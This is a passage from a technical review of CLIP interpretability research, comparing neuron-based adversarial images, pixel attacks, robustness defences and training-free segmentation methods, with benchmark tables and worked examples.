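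The experiment lacks an obvious baseline in which the language model is told nothing about CLIP and is asked only for things that people associate with trucks. If those words had worked equally well, the information about neurons would have added nothing. Trucks and containers appear together in photographs and captions, so CLIP could associate them through many neurons, or through a direction that no single neuron represents.

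Crowded scenes could also contribute to the errors. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects an image contains, the farther its CLIP embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the embedding is about as far from those labels as that of random noise. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), "dog" was among the main concepts in the embedding when the dog was in the centre of the picture, but not when it was at the edge. Gandelsman and colleagues asked for scenes with many objects, which could easily leave the ship small and off to one side. The image would then provide little evidence for "ship", and a small shift in the embedding could change the label CLIP chooses.

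The random-neuron baseline controls for this only in part. The baseline's words may have been harder to draw, which would have made its scenes emptier. Counting the objects and measuring the size of the true object in each set of pictures would show whether the sets were comparable.

The researchers also present heat maps showing how much each part of a picture contributed to the wrong answer. In the published examples, the added objects contributed most and the true object least, which supports the claim that the added objects misled CLIP. The maps provide little evidence about the neurons, because they divide the embedding among image patches, not neurons.

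Two kinds of control would help. The first is a matched picture without the added object. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* to study vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may say the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining. The researchers generated ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept a suspected cause only if at least one of three models differed in accuracy by at least 30 points between the two sets. A CLIP version would need more pictures per set, because a gap of that size can arise by chance with only ten.

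*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives a general reason for such controls. When CLIP's accuracy falls on pictures with unusual backgrounds, the model may have confused two similar classes rather than relied on the background. The study therefore provides COVAR, a set of images in which the researchers vary the visual factors in a controlled way.

The second control would test whether the shared neurons cause the error. Researchers could take each successful picture, replace the second-order effects of the 100 chosen neurons with their averages, and check whether the wrong class still scores higher than the right one. They would need to do the same with 100 other neurons that contribute equally large vectors and compare the results. Gandelsman and colleagues did not report this experiment, so this remains untested. Their results do show that the neuron descriptions help find misleading objects,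 which is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something real about CLIP.

### An igloo in a corridor

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used descriptions of neurons to make misleading images before anyone had applied the idea to CLIP. They studied a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes and described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue". One neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

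This test is better controlled in one respect, because only the igloo changes in the photograph. It also avoids the gap between what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds, since the formulas describe activations and a single weight in the final layer links the neuron to the class. But Mu and Andreas made their examples by hand, report no success rate, and warn against treating such explanations as causal proof.

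They tried the altered images on other networks trained on the same photographs. The igloo fooled only the network they had studied, but turning the water in a swimming hole blue made many of the networks classify the image as a grotto. They suggest that the igloo error is specific to one model, while the grotto error reflects a bias in the training data.

The same check could be run on CLIP by showing the pictures of ships to a separately trained CLIP model. If they fooled it just as often, the more likely explanation would be a general association between the objects and trucks. If they fooled only ViT-B/32, that would suggest a cause specific to that model, such as its shared neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues did not report such a test.

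### How changes to pixels compare

Most research on fooling CLIP uses a different kind of attack, which changes the pixels of an existing photograph by amounts too small to notice. A program looks for the change δ that maximises the classification loss L:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{with every entry of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon$$

Here x is the image and t is the true label. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) sets ε to 1/255, the smallest step in ordinary 8-bit colour. Ten rounds of adjustment cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.12% to 0.74%.

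Pixel attacks are therefore far more reliable than pictures built from shared concepts, but they require the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss, and a new calculation for every image. The concept method also requires access to the model's weights, to describe the neurons, but after that it only has to generate pictures. Its results are also more informative about the model, because a person can read and check a list of objects that make CLIP classify an image as a truck, but usually can't do the same with a pattern of tiny pixel changes.

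Defences against one kind of attack may not help against the other. Xing and colleagues found that the embeddings of pixel-attacked images move unusually little when someone adds slight random noise. Their defence checks for this stability, then alters the image to push its embedding away from where the attack put it. It raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 28.75% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by about 4 points. A generated picture of a ship among misleading objects has no attack pattern hidden in its pixels, so there is no obvious reason for its embedding to be unusually stable.

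### Finding misleading images without neurons

Later researchers have found similar errors by other routes. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. They adjusted the input of an image generator until the model answered "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector found no leopard. Formally, they minimised

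$$-\log p(\text{yes}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p(\text{object detected})\big)$$

The second term stops the generator from drawing a leopard. Each generated picture then served as a query to search billions of web images for real ones that looked similar and had the same effect. One model, PaliGemma, reported leopards in photographs of beads. Across three models and 380 objects, the searches produced about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. In a hand check of part of the results, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

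Augustin and colleagues also ran the baseline that the CLIP study lacks. They had a language model propose misleading scenes without access to the model under test, then searched for matching photographs. For PaliGemma, this found 99,300 images, compared with 221,700 using the optimised pictures. An attacker can therefore find many misleading images using only general knowledge of which things go together, and a language model alone might have done fairly well against CLIP too.

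The study also compared two systems with the same language model but different image encoders. On average, 60% of the images fooled the system with a CLIP encoder and 43% fooled the one with a SigLIP encoder. Some of that difference may be due to the SigLIP system being less likely to report any object, because it also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77% against 83%).

Dreyer and colleagues studied CLIP itself, without needing an image generator. They used sparse-autoencoder features and estimated each feature's importance to a score by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the score changes with it. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how important each feature usually was. They then looked for pictures of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to the class and in which some feature's importance was more than three standard deviations above its usual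 level. They inspected these by hand and found more than 220 failure cases, including ones involving words with two meanings, writing in the picture and misleading visual cues. Larger CLIP models did better on them. These cases come from real photographs, so they are more likely to occur in practice than generated scenes.

*SpurLens* (2025) takes a simpler approach for multimodal language models. It ranks images by how strongly they show a suspected cue and compares the model's error rates at the two ends of the ranking. This can reveal reliance on a cue without access to neurons, but a person or program has to propose the cue first.

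### Training on misleading images as a defence

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the method first, generating the misleading pictures themselves and fine-tuning CLIP on them with the correct labels. They left this for future work, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of it using pictures made from CLIP's neurons. Experiments on related systems give some idea of what to expect.

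| Fine-tuned model | Training images | Accuracy on misleading images | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (Augustin and colleagues) | Real images found by the search, plus images that contain the object | 56.4% → 68.0% | Visual question answering fell by 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Yang and colleagues) | Generated scenes with misleading cues | 35.2% → 78.4% | Overall performance fell by about 14% |

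The second result is more encouraging for the proposed defence, because the training pictures were generated and the test used misleading cues that the model had not trained on. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the original photographs alone, accuracy rose only to 45.6%. However, their held-out test covered only about 25 cues. The drawback is also large, and they suggest that the model had been relying on the same shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. The mix of training pictures probably matters too, because CLIP could learn a new false association if every picture with an elephant were labelled "cat". Augustin and colleagues avoided one-sided training by including twice as many pictures that contained the object as pictures that did not.

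In *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) come close to the proposal by training CLIP itself on generated pictures. Each set contains versions of a scene with elements added, changed or removed, each with a matching caption. The trained model was better at choosing the correct caption from two. Such sets would suit the defence well, because a picture of a cat should get the answer "cat" with or without an elephant in it. But Jia and colleagues designed the sets to teach CLIP how objects and descriptions fit together, and did not choose the added elements for their effect on its neurons.

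*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that images whose pixels were altered to fool CLIP with one text for each class may no longer fool it when richer descriptions replace that text, and that training on such images gives weaker protection. Training on images that also fool CLIP with the richer descriptions made it more robust across 16 datasets. The pictures of ships that CLIP takes for trucks may be similarly fragile, so before using them for training, a defender should check that they still mislead CLIP when the text describes a ship and a truck in more detail.

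Researchers can sometimes correct the classifier that uses CLIP's embeddings without changing CLIP itself. Dreyer and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on the embeddings of a medical CLIP model and found that it treated a red tint as a sign of harmless skin. Adding red to the pictures cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then retrained the classifier while adding random amounts of the red-tint direction to the embeddings, so that the tint no longer predicted the answer. After that, adding red lowered that accuracy by about 5 points instead of 21. Researchers could try the same correction with the second-order direction of a neuron that pushes towards two concepts, but it would weaken the classifier's use of both, including the one it needs.

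## Segmenting objects with neurons chosen by their descriptions

Segmentation means marking which pixels of a picture belong to which object. Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP's neurons can be used for this without further training. To outline a dog, they pick the neurons whose directions in the joint space align most with "dog" and look at where in the picture those neurons fire. They don't use each neuron's list of texts to make this choice.

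### How a model trained on whole images can locate objects

CLIP is trained on whole images and their captions, without object outlines or positions. But its image encoder keeps a separate token for each image patch, with its own neuron activations. Attention heads must copy information from some of these tokens to raise an image's score for "dog", and the most useful tokens are usually those for patches that show the dog.

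In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well this locates objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset with a box drawn around each object. For every patch, they calculated what the last attention layer copies from it to the class token, and compared that vector with the object's name. In a ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box for 65.7% of objects. When they used the patches' own final states instead, the figure was 19.9%, and scores were slightly higher outside the boxes than inside.

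The final patch states probably do so badly because CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone, so training doesn't push them towards matching texts. A map of the object should therefore come from something that does affect the embedding, such as the patches' contributions to the class token or the activations of earlier neurons.

### From 200 neurons to an outline

Gandelsman and colleagues segment an image with ViT-B/32 as follows:

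1. Take the dot product of the class name's text embedding with the direction of each of the 9,216 neurons in layers 8 to 10. Keep the 200 neurons with the largest values, ignoring the sign.
2. Average the activations of these neurons at each patch.
3. Rescale the averages to between 0 and 1.
4. Label everything above 0.5 as the object and the rest as background.

Suppose an image has four patches and the method keeps three neurons:

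| | Dog's head | Dog's body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Label | dog | dog | background | background |

The map shows where the neurons fire, whether or not a later attention head copies their output from those locations. It can therefore be used to find the object, but it doesn't explain why CLIP chose a label.

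### Neurons that point away from the class

Ignoring the sign in step 1 avoids relying on the sign of a principal component, which is arbitrary, but it also lets in neurons that push the embedding away from the class. Suppose neuron D fires at 4 on the grass and nowhere else, and lowers the score for "dog". Adding D's activations to those of the other three neurons changes the rescaled values to 1, 0.67, 0.78 and 0, so the method labels the grass as part of the dog. Subtracting D's activations would give 1, 0.7, 0 and 0.1, which produces the correct outline.

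Researchers could fix the signs by checking whether the class score rises or falls when each neuron fires. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 neurons point away from the class, so it's unclear how much ignoring the signs harms the segmentation.

The ranking may also favour neurons that align with what all text embeddings have in common, and these neurons would appear in the lists for many classes. In their earlier study of attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues removed a similar shared component by subtracting the average heatmap across all ImageNet classes from each heatmap. They don't mention doing this for the neurons.

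### Results on pictures with one main object

The test set, ImageNet-Segmentation, contains 4,276 images with outlined objects. Chefer, Gur and Wolf used it to compare heatmaps in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), and later studies have kept their three measures:

- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label.
- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures overlap. For the object, it divides the number of pixels that are in both the predicted and the true region by the number that are in either. It does the same for the background and averages the two results.
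- Mean average precision (mAP) uses the map before the cut. It goes through the pixels from the highest value to the lowest. At each object pixel, it records what share of the pixels so far belong to the object, and it averages these shares.

In the example with neuron D, three of the four patches have the right label, so accuracy is 75%. The overlap is 2/3 for the dog and 1/2 for the background, so the mIoU is 58.3%. The patches rank in the order head, grass, body, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83.3%.

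Accuracy can be misleading when the object is small. If a dog fills 20% of a picture, labelling everything as background gives 80% accuracy but an mIoU of only 40%.

| Map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 78.1% | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| TextSpan | 76.5% | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Raw attention | 69.6% | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | 68.9% | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| GradCAM | 67.3% | 39.3 | 61.9 |

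"TextSpan" here means the direct-effect maps of image patches from the study that introduced that algorithm.

The neuron maps score highest on all three measures, but their lead over TextSpan is small. The lead also depends on choices such as using 200 neurons and a threshold of 0.5, and Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how the scores change with other values. The threshold can't explain the lead in mAP, which is computed without it.

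The older methods may be stronger than the table suggests. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) also compared heatmaps from a CLIP vision transformer on these images, and reported 62.0 mIoU for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method and 54.5 for TextSpan. The table has these two methods in the opposite order, so the neuron method's lead of about one point is weak evidence that neurons generally make better maps.

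The test also can't show whether the neurons respond specifically to the named class. Each picture mainly shows one central object, so a method can do well by marking whatever stands out. In Helbling and colleagues' comparison, attention maps from DINO, which was trained on images without captions, reached 69.4 mIoU without using the class name. A useful control would be to choose the 200 neurons using the wrong class name and see how far the scores fall.

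### Why neuron maps cover more of the object

In the published examples, the neuron maps cover more of each object than the direct-effect maps, which highlight a few distinctive parts. This is probably because a head's attention weights sum to one. If a head attends strongly to a dog's face, it has less attention left for the body, and the face may be enough to identify the dog. A neuron has no such limit and can fire strongly on every patch that shows fur.

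Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on both the face and the body, and a head gives them attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1. The head passes on 2.4 from the face and 0.4 from the body. If the background contributes nothing, the body's rescaled value in the head's map is 0.17, well below the cutoff. In the neuron's own map, both patches have a value of 1. Averaging the maps of many neurons also helps, because neurons for different parts of the object can cover patches that others miss.

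### A harder test with many classes

Bu and Gandelsman tested segmentation with the ResNet model RN50x16 on PASCAL Context, where a program must choose among many classes for each pixel. The score they quote for a competing method comes from the version with 59 classes and no background class, so they appear to have used that version too.

For each class, they chose the k neuron-head pairs whose directions were most similar to the class name. The score map for class c is

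$$\hat{L}_c(I) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} Z^{n_r}(I) \circ L_c^{h_r}(I)$$

Here $Z^{n_r}$ is the activation map of the neuron in pair r. The map $L_c^{h_r}$ shows how much the pair's head contributes towards the class name from each location, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each location gets the class with the highest score.

Multiplying the neuron map by the head map keeps the places where both are high. In one published example, the neuron map for "dog" also highlights a cat. Suppose the neuron map is 4 on the dog and 3 on the cat, while the head map is 0.5 on the dog and 0.1 on the cat. The products are 2 and 0.3, which separate the animals much better than 4 and 3 do.

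| Method | Model | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps alone | RN50x16 | 16.5 |
| Self-self attention | RN50x16 | 22.2 |
| MaskCLIP | RN50x16 | 22.8 |
| Head maps alone | RN50x16 | 24.7 |
| Neuron maps × head maps | RN50x16 | 26.2 |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 40.1 |

MaskCLIP drops the last layer's attention weights and compares each location's own output with the class names. Self-self attention lets each location gather information from locations similar to itself. The head maps alone beat MaskCLIP by 1.9 points, and multiplying them by the neuron maps adds another 1.5, for a total gain of 3.4 points.

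The best score also required 20,000 pairs per class; with 100, the mIoU was 20.0. Bu and Gandelsman found it surprising that more pairs helped, because similarity to the class name drops sharply further down the list and the maps become noisier. They do not establish why it happens.

With 20,000 pairs for each of 59 classes, the average pair is on the lists of eight classes, so most of the chosen pairs can't be specific to one class. The long lists may work because errors in many weak maps cancel out. Or the combined neuron maps may show only that something is there, while the head maps separate the classes. Repeating the test with random pairs, and reporting the head maps' score for each list length, would help distinguish these explanations. The result is poor evidence that a few well-labelled pairs can outline an object.

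Part of the gap to SC-CLIP comes from the model. RN50x16 shrinks the image by a factor of 32, while ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide. *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists MaskCLIP at 26.4 with ViT-B/16, compared with 22.8 here, so changing the model gains about 4 points with that method. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from SC-CLIP's changes to attention, which let each patch gather information from related patches.

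### Register neurons and misplaced attention peaks

Heatmaps from vision transformers often have bright spots in the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to patch tokens with unusually long vectors. They retrained the model with extra tokens, called registers, that could take over the role of those patch tokens.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the retraining by using register neurons to move the long vectors. To find these neurons, they located the tokens with long vectors in many images, averaged the activation of each neuron in earlier layers at those tokens, and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages. To move a long vector, they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen token and set that neuron's activations at all other tokens to zero. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

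A high peak on the background can make the object faint in a rescaled attention map. Suppose the class token's attention is 3 on the object, 1 on most of the background and 21 on one background patch. After rescaling, the object's value is only 0.1. If the peak moves to a token outside the image, the object's value rises to 1.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-Segmentation with OpenCLIP's attention maps. Moving the peaks to an extra token raised the overlap score from 34.7 to 40.0 and mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. These overlap scores can't be compared with the 59.0 for neuron maps, because Jiang and colleagues must have calculated overlap differently. With 76% of the pixels correct, an average over object and background would be at least 38, which is higher than the 34.7 they reported.

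The benefit seems mostly limited to attention maps. When Jiang and colleagues trained a simple segmentation classifier on OpenCLIP's patch tokens, the extra token raised its mIoU only from 40.2 to 40.3.

Bu and Gandelsman tried a similar change in RN50x16, where the attention peak is always in the bottom right corner. It raised mIoU by 0.36 points with 100 pairs, but with longer lists it made almost no difference or lowered mIoU. This makes sense because each location is assigned the class that scores highest there. If every head attends ten times more to the corner, the scores of all 59 classes there become ten times larger, so the highest-scoring class stays the same.

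### How these results compare in 2026

The table shows scores on the 59-class version of PASCAL Context. Test procedures vary, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Method | What it adds to CLIP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch states | Nothing | 9.2 |
| Bu and Gandelsman (RN50x16) | Nothing | 26.2 |
| TraceCLIP (ViT-B/16) | Changed attention | 36.6 |
| SC-CLIP (ViT-L/14) | Changed attention | 40.6 |
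| Li and colleagues (ViT-B/16) | Attention patterns from an image generator | 44.9 |
| CorrCLIPv2 | Other vision models and a bank of unlabelled images | 56.8 |
| CAT-Seg | Training on outlined objects | 63.3 |

The TraceCLIP results suggest that the neuron and head maps lack a way for similar patches to share information. Patch contributions from the last layer score 22.9 when used directly, close to the 24.7 for head maps in the ResNet. Liu and colleagues therefore use the contributions only for a rough first labelling. They then let similar patches share information, but limit sharing between regions with different labels. This raises the score to 36.6.

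*CorrCLIPv2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to outline the objects in a picture without naming them, and lets patches exchange information only within each object. It also looks up similar objects in about 118,000 unlabelled photographs and averages CLIP's features for them, so an unusual background has less influence on the label. Across 22 datasets from fields such as medicine and agriculture, the method averaged 43 mIoU, compared with 37 for the best method trained on outlined objects.

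The neuron maps from ViT-B/32 appear to have no published score on a many-class test. The closest evidence is for the direct-effect maps, which scored only slightly lower than the neuron maps on ImageNet-Segmentation. *MAVISEG* (2026) reports 43.4 mIoU for the direct-effect maps on PASCAL VOC, compared with 52.7 for a map taken directly from an image generator. On ADE20K and Cityscapes, the direct-effect maps scored higher than the generator's map.
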